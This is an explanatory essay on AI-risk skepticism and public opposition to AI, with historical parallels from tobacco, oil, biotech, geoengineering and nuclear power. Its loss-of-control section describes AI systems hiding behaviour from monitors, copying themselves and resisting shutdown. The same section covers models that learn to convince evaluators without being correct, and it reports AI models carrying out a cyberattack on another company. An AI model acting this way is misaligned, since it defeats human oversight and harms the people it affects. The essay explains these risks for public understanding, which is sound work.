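# Political skepticism about AI risk, public opposition to AI, and their effects on AI development

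## What skepticism about AI risk and opposition to AI are

Skepticism about AI risk is doubt that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Public opposition to AI is citizens' dislike of the technology or its infrastructure, expressed in polls, votes, protests and permit disputes. Both have come to influence politics in the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, and they seem to have opposite effects. Officials who doubt the danger have little reason to fund research on it or pass laws to guard against it. Citizens who distrust AI may vote for candidates who promise limits, or fight the construction of a data center (a building that houses the computers AI runs on) near their homes. It is hard to establish how much either one changes the course of AI, partly because people use the same few words for quite different attitudes.

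### Superintelligence and why some researchers fear it

Most of the disputed warnings concern superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. No company has announced such a system. Many leading companies intend to build one in the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition with more than 71,000 signatures. Their work centers on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These models need vast amounts of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, which engineers often measure in operations.

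The central fear is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Three conditions would all have to hold. The systems would need the ability to undermine control, for instance by hiding their behavior from monitors, carrying out long plans and defeating attempts to stop them. They would need a tendency to use that ability. And people would have to give them enough access to do damage. A system with broad access to a cloud computing platform might copy itself to new machines, while a customer service chatbot lacks the access to do so.

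Newcomers usually find the tendency to resist control the strangest condition, since nobody would set out to build a machine that resists its makers. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it could arise by accident. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That mistake was harmless, but the worry is that a far more capable system with an equally wrong goal might resist shutdown, because shutdown would get in the way of almost any goal, and that human feedback might not fix the problem, because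 it corrects only the errors that humans can spot. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion," in which machines design better machines until they far surpass people. Such a process might leave little time to fix an early flaw.

Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not work on their own for long enough to escape control, and that the relevant abilities had appeared only in rudimentary form in laboratories. Part of that judgment was soon outdated. In July 2026 OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists self-replication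 and resistance to shutdown among the behaviors that researchers now track. Some people inside AI companies are also alarmed. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed with him that the labs were gambling with people's lives, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). AI safety is research and policy for keeping advanced AI from causing serious harm, including loss of human control.

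### Three attitudes that people confuse

Some people doubt that AI risk is real, some oppose rules on AI regardless of the risk, and some dislike AI itself. These attitudes often occur together, but a person can hold any one of them without the others.

The computer scientist Cal Newport is skeptical about superintelligent machines. "We have no idea how to create such machines," he writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, and he expects the leading labs to cause "cyber mayhem" rather than catastrophe. He still calls OpenAI's experiments reckless and advocates intervention against the labs that run them, though he wants AI innovation to continue.

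People can oppose rules on AI without doubting that it is dangerous. An official could accept every warning, admire the technology, and still vote against American limits because they think China would then build the same systems first. President Donald Trump makes this argument but also doubts the danger, having called an AI takeover a "HOAX," according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The argument does not depend on that doubt, and it arguably gets stronger the more powerful one thinks AI will be.

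One example of dislike of AI is the complaint in Tech Policy Press' *What Happens When Superintelligence Doesn't Appear in a Few Months* that misdirected AI investment deprives people of jobs, health and the ability to think critically. The writer seems to doubt that superintelligence is near, but the complaint does not depend on that doubt. A laid-off illustrator could agree with all of it while fearing superintelligence and favoring strict rules.

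Some people also worry about AI risk without opposing AI in general. The Future of Life Institute petition asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for it, but the same page praises AI tools that "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity." Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI run companies that build frontier models, and ABC News reported that both men have asked for more government oversight of them. So a poll showing that most people dislike AI is weak evidence that they fear extinction, and a senator's vote against an AI bill is weak evidence that the senator thinks the danger is imaginary.

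### Intellectual and politicized skepticism

People who doubt AI risk also differ in their aims. Intellectual skepticism is doubt expressed to understand the question better, while politicized skepticism is doubt expressed publicly to achieve something else. The model for the latter is the tobacco strategy of promoting doubt about a profitable product's risks so that governments do not regulate it. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018) applied the idea of politicized skepticism to superintelligence and found only limited signs of it at the time. Baum suggested that some AI researchers played down superintelligence for a reason other than profit, which was to protect their field's reputation and funding.

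Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, seems to be a fair example of the intellectual kind of skeptic. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) calls the evidence for a path to superintelligence flimsy and argues that talk of it leads people to trust brittle systems too much. He grants that the people who warn of catastrophe are well-meaning experts, and he wants policy to address the most likely harms.

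An outsider can say little more than what a skeptic's motive appears to be. A chief executive who calls the risk overblown may believe it, may want to avoid regulation, or both, and would use the same words in each case. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) say in their introduction that they will reveal critics' motivations at least implicitly, but they later concede that they cannot in good faith say whether any skeptic has a hidden agenda. They sort doubters by what they claim, separating denialists, who dismiss the danger altogether, from skeptics, who accept some risk but question its extent.

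Better evidence of motive sometimes becomes public, as when lawsuits in the United States forced the release of millions of internal tobacco industry documents, which exposed the companies' hidden part in manipulating research. The European Environment Agency notes that outsiders have no such view into most other industries, but they can observe patterns across many cases. Since the mid-1990s, numerous studies have found that industry-funded research tends to favor the sponsors' products, according to The Intercept's *How Self-Appointed Guardians of Sound Science Tip the Scales Toward Industry* (2016). Such a pattern can justify suspicion of a body of work, but it doesn't prove anything about an individual author.

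Tracey Brown, who directs the British charity Sense About Science, objected in the same article that journalists ask who paid for a study when they should ask whether it is sound. She is right on the question of truth, since a self-interested argument can be correct, and catastrophe from AI may be as unlikely as some interested parties maintain. People who warn about AI also face suspicion about their motives. James O'Sullivan, in Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, traces the story of a coming superintelligence to "particular corridors of power" and finds little scientific consensus behind it. Companies that warn about their own products may hope to look responsible or to advertise how powerful the products are. Researchers can study the effects of such arguments without settling these questions, because a speech that persuades a committee to drop a bill has the same effect on the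 bill whether or not the speaker believed it.

### The American institutions involved

Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where federal, state and local governments each control some of the decisions that affect AI. Congress, the national legislature, passes federal laws and decides how much federal agencies may spend. The 50 states have their own legislatures and governors and can pass their own AI laws, but a national law or order can override or block state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal government. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it, as Trump did in 2025 with Joe Biden's order on AI oversight. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Cities and counties control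 most land-use decisions, so a company that wants to build a data center usually needs their permission.

Institutional rules include the binding limits on AI that these bodies, or similar ones abroad, set and enforce, such as licenses, thresholds, mandatory reviews and bans. The terms of a treaty or the enforceable rules of a single organization would also count, but a company's voluntary promise does not.

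### Two causal chains

Skepticism about AI risk could weaken AI safety by influencing officials. If politicians, companies or commentators cast doubt on the risk, officials may come to share that doubt, or find it useful, and then withhold money from safety research and block, weaken or repeal laws. As a result, researchers would know less about how to make AI safe, and developers would face fewer limits.

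Public opposition could restrain AI through votes, laws and permits. Citizens who dislike AI can elect candidates who share their view, press legislators for limits, or oppose a data center at a county meeting. If legislatures and local boards respond, companies could build less, later or under stricter conditions.

Each chain has steps that may not hold. An official who already opposed regulation may adopt skepticism as a justification, in which case the same bill would have died without it. For opposition, the doubtful step is often salience, which is how important people consider an issue compared with others. A voter may want strict AI laws but still choose a candidate based on food prices. A company that loses a permit in one county may build in the next, and a smaller data center does not by itself make the models inside it safer. The chains also affect each other, since officials who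 doubt the risk still have to face voters who dislike the technology.

A long causal chain tends to have a smaller final effect than its first step suggests, because each step passes on only part of the effect before it. Suppose an advertisement changes the opinion of 5 in every 100 people who see it, and 1 in 10 of those people changes their vote as a result. The advertisement then changes 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 votes per viewer, or 5 votes per 1,000 viewers. A researcher who measured only opinions would have found an effect ten times as large. Five votes in a thousand can decide a close race, but any effect on legislation still depends on the winner getting a law passed.

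### Which evidence can show cause

Anyone who says that skepticism cut safety funding is comparing the actual world with one in which everyone kept quiet about their doubts and all else stayed the same. Nobody can observe that second world, and kinds of evidence differ mainly in how well they substitute for it.

A randomized experiment is the best way to do this. Researchers show a skeptical message to a randomly chosen half of a large group and a neutral text to the rest. Random assignment makes the halves alike on average, so if their later answers clearly differ, the message very probably caused the difference. However, such studies usually measure only what people tell a survey within minutes of reading. Researchers also can't use this method to test the effects of presidents or legislatures, because they can't assign them at random.

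Sometimes events split places into groups almost at random. Towns where a ballot measure against data centers barely passed probably resemble towns where it barely failed, so a later gap in construction between them is decent evidence of the measure's effect. Researchers can also compare how states change after some adopt a law and others do not. These comparisons can support causal conclusions, but only if the groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, and critics can reasonably dispute that assumption.

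The documentary record may be the best evidence of whether opposition affected a single decision. If a county board backed a project, heard hours of angry testimony, and then cited that testimony in refusing the permit, it would be unreasonable to deny that opposition mattered. Stated reasons can still be pretexts, however, and one county's record is a poor guide to the effect of opposition across the country.

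Most of the remaining evidence shows only association, meaning that two things occur together. If federal spending on AI safety falls the year after a president calls the danger a hoax, the cause might be the president's statement or a budget cut across all of science. The apparent effect can also be the cause. Counties with the most data centers may have the most opponents of data centers because people object to what they live beside, not because opposition attracts construction. Similarly, a super PAC that backs likely winners will have a high win rate whether or not its advertisements persuade anyone.

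Historical comparison is an even weaker way to measure the size of an effect, because AI is a different product under different laws. But it can show that a mechanism is possible if an industry once delayed regulation by spreading doubt, and a historian with access to the files can trace how that worked. The comparison is also biased toward dramatic cases, because historians write more about campaigns that changed policy than about those that failed.

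## The tobacco precedent and the 2018 forecast about superintelligence

The tobacco industry ran the classic campaign of politicized skepticism. Lawsuits exposed its files, so historians can trace the campaign almost from its first meeting. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway did so in a 2010 book, which Farnam Street's *Merchants Of Doubt* quotes at length. In 2018, Baum asked whether companies and their allies might politicize skepticism about superintelligence in the same way.

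### How cigarette makers promoted doubt

The evidence against cigarettes was already considerable by the early 1950s. The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a 1950 article in a leading American medical journal confirmed the link, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1953 researchers in New York showed that cigarette tar painted on mouse skin caused fatal cancers, and the press gave the result enormous attention.

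On December 15 of that year, the presidents of four tobacco companies met John Hill, who ran one of the largest American public relations firms, at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The presidents thought publicizing information they already had would be enough, but Hill disagreed. He concluded that "scientific doubts must remain" and told them to sponsor new research, expect a long campaign, and put the word "research" in their committee's name, because a message in favor of cigarettes would need science behind it.

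The companies followed this advice for decades. Their Tobacco Industry Research Committee paid for studies that might cast doubt on the link to cancer. They polled the public to plan their messages and sent booklets to doctors, journalists and policymakers. They told editors that responsible journalism meant presenting both sides, and then supplied the industry's side. Many of their arguments relied on real gaps in knowledge. In 1954, for example, nobody could fully explain why some smokers get lung cancer and others don't. That gap did not make smoking any safer, and the executives acknowledged the evidence in private. NYU's *Merchants of Doubt* quotes a 1969 proposal from the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson that reads, "Doubt is our product." *Conspiring to Fight Science* reprints another line from the proposal, which calls doubt "the means of establishing a controversy."

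The tobacco companies may have borrowed some of their methods from the sugar industry. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the sugar industry set up a research foundation in 1943, and the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director in 1954.

In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) use a mathematical model of such a campaign to argue that it can mislead even policymakers who reason correctly from all the evidence they have. The model covers two techniques. A company can spread independent research that happens to support its position, or it can fund new research and publish only the results it likes.

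A made-up example shows how the latter can work. Suppose a product is harmful and small studies reach the right answer 70 percent of the time. Its maker pays for 20 studies, of which 14 find harm and 6 do not, and publishes only the 6, without falsifying any results. A finding of no harm is 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 times as likely if the product is safe as if it is harmful. An official who starts out undecided and takes the 6 studies at face value will put the odds that the product is safe at 2.33⁶, or about 160 to 1. With all 20 studies, the official would have put the odds that it is harmful at about 880 to 1. Weatherall and colleagues add that journalists who try to be fair to both sides can unintentionally have a similar effect on the public.

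*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that a 1998 legal settlement dissolved the tobacco industry's research bodies and that a 2006 verdict barred American tobacco companies from re-creating them. It also blames the industry's disinformation for significant delays in addressing the harm from tobacco. It seems very likely that disinformation caused such delays, though nobody can say how fast governments would have acted without it in a country where so many voters smoked.

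### From cigarettes to fossil fuels

Oreskes and Conway found the same methods, and some of the same people, in disputes over acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. A handful of once-prominent scientists did almost no original research on these subjects, yet reporters quoted them as experts and politicians cited them to justify doing nothing.

Money was part of the reason, but Oreskes and Conway (2022), in *From Anti-Government to Anti-Science*, argue that the main motive was hostility to government regulation, which many American conservatives saw as a step toward socialism. They write that the doubters "doubted the science because they opposed these laws and treaties." If so, politicized skepticism can come from people who would lose no money from the regulation.

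The best measurements of the strategy come from a study of an oil company. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared what the company told different audiences. They gathered 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements in *The New York Times* written like editorials). They rated each document by whether it acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and that humans cause it. Among the documents that took a position, 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of the internal papers acknowledged it. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, while 81 percent expressed doubt. The company urged, "Let's not rush to a decision at Kyoto," in 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate limits on emissions.

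The files also contain evidence of intent. In a 1980 communications plan, Exxon noted that public decisions about carbon dioxide could limit the burning of fossil fuels, and it aimed the plan at "opinion leaders who are not scientists." By 1989 the company planned to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions." ExxonMobil has denied suppressing climate research. Supran and Oreskes agree, since its scientists published their work, but they conclude that the company misled the public.

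The researchers' figure for internal papers depends on which doubts they judged reasonable. They excused doubts that warming was real in documents up to 1990, and doubts that humans caused it in documents up to 1995, because the United Nations' climate panel reached those conclusions in those years. Without this allowance, only 3 of 18 internal papers plainly acknowledged human-caused warming, and 11 mixed acknowledgment with doubt. Even so, 14 of the 18 contained at least some acknowledgment, compared with 5 of 26 advertorials. The study did not test whether the advertisements changed any law.

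### What Baum saw in 2018

Baum found nothing on this scale in the debate about superintelligence. Skeptics were not buying advertisements, and they mostly did not attack the scholars they disagreed with. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni did publish a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who warns about superintelligence, to Donald Trump. Etzioni later apologized, which the harshest climate skeptics do not do.

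However, there were hints, most clearly from AI researchers who seemed to be protecting their field's reputation and funding. Early researchers had made grand predictions that failed, and criticism such as the 1973 Lighthill report helped persuade funders to cut their support. Researchers call such a slump an "AI winter." Those who had lived through one had reason to fear that excited talk of superintelligence would cause another, and might play the idea down regardless of its merits. Baum thought this motive was weaker in 2018 than it had been, because AI had real accomplishments by then and its researchers had no trouble finding jobs.

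Baum also mentions the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose doubts seemed to serve a larger story about human progress, and two technology executives, Eric Schmidt of Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. One observer had guessed that Zuckerberg wanted people to see software as friendly so they would not see Facebook as risky. Baum says this may be conjecture and that he knows of no documentation of Pinker's motives. His evidence that anyone had politicized the subject was therefore thin, as he more or less admits.

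### When he expected more

Baum's main prediction was that if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across many domains, became profitable, the companies developing it would become highly motivated to protect it from outside restrictions. They could afford a campaign as large as any that the tobacco or oil companies had run. In the historical cases, companies generally promoted doubt only when profits were at stake. Corporations including Google, Microsoft and Tencent were already working on artificial general intelligence, but nobody knew how much money it would make.

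A company can publicly dispute a risk that its own researchers accept. ExxonMobil's scientists had confirmed climate change while its advertisements disputed it. Technology companies could likewise campaign to cast doubt on the danger of superintelligence even if the people building these systems took it seriously. In a survey of 45 projects, only two dismissed the danger. However, the founders of Facebook and Alphabet held most of the voting power in their companies, so they could resist shareholders who wanted such a campaign.

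The evidence on ideology was more mixed. A survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs found that they mostly held liberal views but shared conservatives' opposition to government regulation, which is the part of conservative ideology most relevant here. Employees of AI companies gave mainly to Democrats, while the companies themselves had recently shifted donations toward Republicans. Baum took this split as a sign that companies might promote doubt even if their engineers objected.

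He also saw that a company could instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment. Or it could praise the safety of its own designs and cast doubt on its rivals' designs, as car manufacturers do.

### Why doubt might work better for AI

Baum thought that a campaign of doubt about superintelligence could be more effective than earlier ones, and gave four reasons.

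Doctors rather than tobacco farmers studied the effects of smoking, but much of the knowledge needed to judge the danger of superintelligence belongs to the people who would build it. Regulation would restrict their work, which gives them a reason to reassure the public, and their expertise may make that reassurance persuasive. Their position also makes their warnings more persuasive, though Baum says little about that.

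Many mainstream AI researchers also had honest doubts, without being paid to express them. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), written before his paper with Ambartsoumean, Yampolskiy recounts that in 2009 a panel of the main American AI society reported overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion. A politician or company can quote such researchers, who will sound more credible than a paid spokesman because they have no obvious stake.

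The uncertainty is also unusually hard to resolve. Climate scientists can start from fairly simple physics and demonstrate some of it in a laboratory. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence, and they cannot build a superintelligence to test whether it is dangerous if it might cause a catastrophe merely by existing. Baum therefore considered scientific consensus on superintelligence less likely than it had been on climate change.

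Finally, some of the companies (Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu) run the services through which people find information, whereas cigarette makers had to buy space in newspapers. Baum wrote that the companies could use their control over what people read to promote doubt, but he did not claim that they would.

### The forecasts

| What Baum expected in 2018 | What would count against it |
|---|---|
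| If AI becomes very profitable and regulation threatens the profits, companies will have a strong motive to promote doubt | High profits and serious bills, but no company-funded campaign of doubt |
| Companies that promote doubt will mainly dispute the risks | Companies argue chiefly that superintelligence is impossible |
| Some companies may instead profess concern in order to avoid regulation | Companies that voice concern also accept binding rules that cost them money |
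| Opponents of regulation will be likelier than others to politicize the subject | Politicized doubt is equally common among supporters of regulation |
| A new AI winter could revive doubt meant to protect the field | A slump comes and researchers do not play down superintelligence |
| Experts are less likely to reach consensus than they were on climate change | A broad scientific consensus forms |
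| Politicized doubt would be highly effective | A large campaign leaves opinion and law unchanged |

The right-hand column is an inference from Baum's argument, because he gave no dates, probabilities or tests. The forecasts about companies are hard to refute together, because a company that dismisses the danger fits one of them and a company that warns of it may fit another. Only a company's conduct toward actual regulation can provide much evidence for or against them.

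### What he proposed to do

Baum wanted people who discuss superintelligence to know that others might exploit their doubts. An honest skeptic could then turn down a speaking invitation from someone who only wanted to use them for political ends. He also proposed more work toward scientific consensus, talks with AI companies before their policies hardened, and good practice in correcting misinformation. In *October Newsletter*, Baum describes a companion paper that puts more weight on stopping misinformation before it spreads. Above all, he wanted the AI community to insist that nobody abuse the burden of proof for private gain, because it could be too late to act once the uncertainty is gone.

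These proposals are modest, and the evidence for some of them is discouraging. Baum points out that consensus on climate change did not end climate skepticism. Talking to companies early might help if their leaders are undecided, but it is hard to see why it would outweigh the profits he expected to motivate them.

### Objections to the comparison

The greatest weakness of the tobacco comparison is that doctors could count lung cancers, while nobody has observed a superintelligence. Supran and Oreskes could call some of ExxonMobil's doubts unreasonable because a scientific body had settled the relevant questions by 1990 and 1995. No such date exists for superintelligence, so by their standard, nearly every doubt about it would be reasonable. In the 2021 paper, Yampolskiy compares the AI industry to tobacco and oil companies and calls it denial to reject the risks of existing AI. But he accepts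 the word "skepticism" for doubts about future superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test such a system yet. The tobacco comparison is stronger when the dispute is about things that present systems have already done.

Critics of AI companies sometimes rely on how similar arguments against AI regulation sound to earlier arguments against regulating tobacco. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) print three unlabeled quotations and invite readers to guess their subjects. One is from a doctor who, speaking about tobacco in 1965, told Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but anyone who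 weighs a costly law against an uncertain harm will sound like this, including people who turn out to be right.

Casper and colleagues have better evidence about an article that called for AI policy to meet a high standard of evidence. The article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies. Even so, they warn readers against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as part of the same group. They argue that governments should pass rules that produce evidence, such as requirements for companies to disclose more, because governments that wait for evidence only companies hold may never get it. This approach seems right, and it doesn't require anyone to prove a motive.

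If a company would deny a danger whether or not it existed, its denial is almost no evidence either way, and the arguments have to be judged directly. Some of them come from people with no evident stake. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), for example, is an academic journal article that reviews the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk. Baum takes no side on whether the skeptics are right. He allows that superintelligence may never exist or may not be dangerous. Even if it is dangerous, he grants, regulation could make matters worse, and politicized skepticism might then do some good by preventing it. He still thinks the historical record gives reason to expect such skepticism to do harm.

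The comparison is also weakened by the fact that some AI companies, unlike tobacco companies, publicize the danger of their product. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco strategy, drawing attention to future catastrophes so that governments neglect present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that a European Commission document from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president repeated a warning of extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised voluntary rules. Within months,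 he writes, she was pushing to weaken the European Union's main AI law.

That sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT's release in late 2022 may have alarmed both executives and officials. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) adds a more specific motive, since burdensome regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that independent experts are just as worried as company employees, and that some company leaders were worried before they had companies. Dario Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. Several researchers have left AI companies to warn about the danger, and at least one of them risked losing about $2 million in equity. This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. It is weaker evidence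 about the companies' lobbying, because a sincere belief can also be useful to a company, and the employees who hold it may not be the ones who decide which laws to oppose.

Tobacco companies, too, sometimes posed as responsible by signing voluntary agreements on labels and marketing. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document for a major British company showed that they knew the agreements did not work. They promoted the agreements anyway, to head off mandatory rules and gain access to governments. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, similarly accuses AI companies of funding ethics centers and safety work nearly always as an alternative to legislation. An AI company that warns of extinction and then fights a law that would bind it is open to this charge even if its leaders believe the warning. A company that supports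 such a law has a better defense, unless the law would cost its smaller rivals more.

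## Earlier technologies that opposition or rules slowed

Cigarette makers used doubt to delay rules on a dangerous product. In other industries, objections or rules slowed a technology, even when it promised large profits or public benefits. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for situations in which someone could expect to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nuclear power and geoengineering among the cases it has investigated, and genetically modified crops and biological weapons among those it has not.

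### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Biologists were also the first to object, and some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. No law required it, but researchers appear to have complied.

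In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most research on recombinant DNA, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, issued similar guidelines in 1976, and scientists it funded had to follow them.

The delay was short. About seven months passed between the letter and the conference, and less than two years between the letter and the guidelines. Public opposition also delayed work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted some of the research in July 1976 and allowed it again under a city ordinance in early 1977. Safer recombinant DNA experiments continued throughout, and private companies did not have to follow the guidelines unless they took federal money. By 1978 scientists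 working with the company Genentech had made human insulin in bacteria. The government soon relaxed its guidelines as the feared accidents did not occur.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Scientists such as Matthew Meselson of Harvard opposed biological weapons. Meselson argued that the United States had little to gain from pioneering a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. President Richard Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile them.

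The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons, but the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the program until 1992. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concedes that governments will do widely condemned things in secret, and cites Soviet biological weapons research as the best example the group could think of.

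The treaty had no inspection system, so other members had no reliable way to catch the violation. It also explains less of American restraint than it might seem to, because Nixon had ended the program before the treaty existed. The treaty may still have discouraged later presidents from restarting it.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Environmental groups such as Greenpeace led the opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe in the late 1990s. Many shoppers agreed, having recently learned from the "mad cow" epidemic that official assurances about food could be wrong. Supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their own-brand products, and activists tore up test fields.

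In 1999 several members of the European Union, including France and Italy, acted on the objections by announcing that they would block new approvals of GM crops until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing. The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. There is little doubt that opposition caused the halt, because the governments had stated what they were doing and why.

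European farmers rarely planted GM crops even after approvals resumed. They have grown only one on any scale, an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved before the freeze, and most of it grows in Spain. But GM crops spread quickly elsewhere. By 2004 GM varieties covered about 85 percent of American soybean fields, and European farmers fed imported GM soy to their animals. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States.

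### The SCoPEx experiment

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. Harvard researchers designed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, to release a small amount of reflective particles from a high-altitude balloon and measure how they behaved. The researchers planned a 2021 flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing any particles.

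Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, objected to the test flight anyway. In Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* (2021), campaigners call solar geoengineering a "dangerous distraction" from cutting emissions. Critics also fear that temperatures would rise rapidly if a large program stopped. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight, and the Harvard team suspended its plans.

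It is less clear why the experiment ended for good in March 2024. It had been conceived ten years earlier, according to Frumkin and Peng in Harvard's student newspaper. Shaw and Stock announced Harvard's decision in *An Update on SCoPEx* without giving a reason. The lead scientist, Frank Keutsch, said it was time to pursue "other innovative research avenues," according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. Opposition clearly stopped the Swedish flight and probably contributed to the end of the experiment, though Keutsch may simply have found better uses for his time after three years without a launch.

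The field has grown since then. The company Stardust wants to sell its sunlight-reflecting particle technology to governments, and a British agency is spending £56.8 million on research that includes small outdoor experiments (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). A start-up called Make Sunsets left Mexico after the government said it would ban geoengineering, but it still launches balloons carrying sulfur dioxide. More than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Iceland in October 2026 (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026).

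*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), an AI Impacts case study of geoengineering, describes a taboo that limited the field to one or two papers a year before 2006. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen then broke the taboo, and by 2009 the field was producing more than 50 a year. The study argues that countries will not deploy the technology without outdoor experiments. Activists oppose those experiments partly because nobody has shown that the technology is safe, though that is hard to show without them.

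### Nuclear power

Opposition to nuclear power began with people who lived near proposed plants. Another case study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), compares several countries. It reports that protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, and that similar local campaigns grew into national organizations.

Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine, and Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan and mass protests at home, and it shut the last one in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's plants caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution.

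In France, by contrast, the government announced a huge nuclear building program after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate, and nuclear plants came to supply about 70 percent of the country's electricity. Worldwide nuclear capacity kept rising after Chernobyl, though more slowly, according to GZERO Media (2026).

### How much did opposition slow American reactors?

In the United States, opposition to nuclear power grew while construction costs rose and demand for electricity fell short of forecasts. Any of these could have stopped reactor projects, and it is difficult to say how much each contributed, a difficulty known as the attribution problem.

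By the end of 1982, American utilities had canceled 100 reactors, which made up 45 percent of the nuclear capacity they had ordered. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) collected the reasons from utilities and from regulators' written decisions.

| Reason cited | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 52 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
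| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 |
| Other sources of power became cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused permission | 6 |

The figures add up to 157 because most cancellations had more than one reason, so they do not measure each reason's share of responsibility. The Energy Information Administration warned that the number of times people cited a reason is an imprecise guide to its importance.

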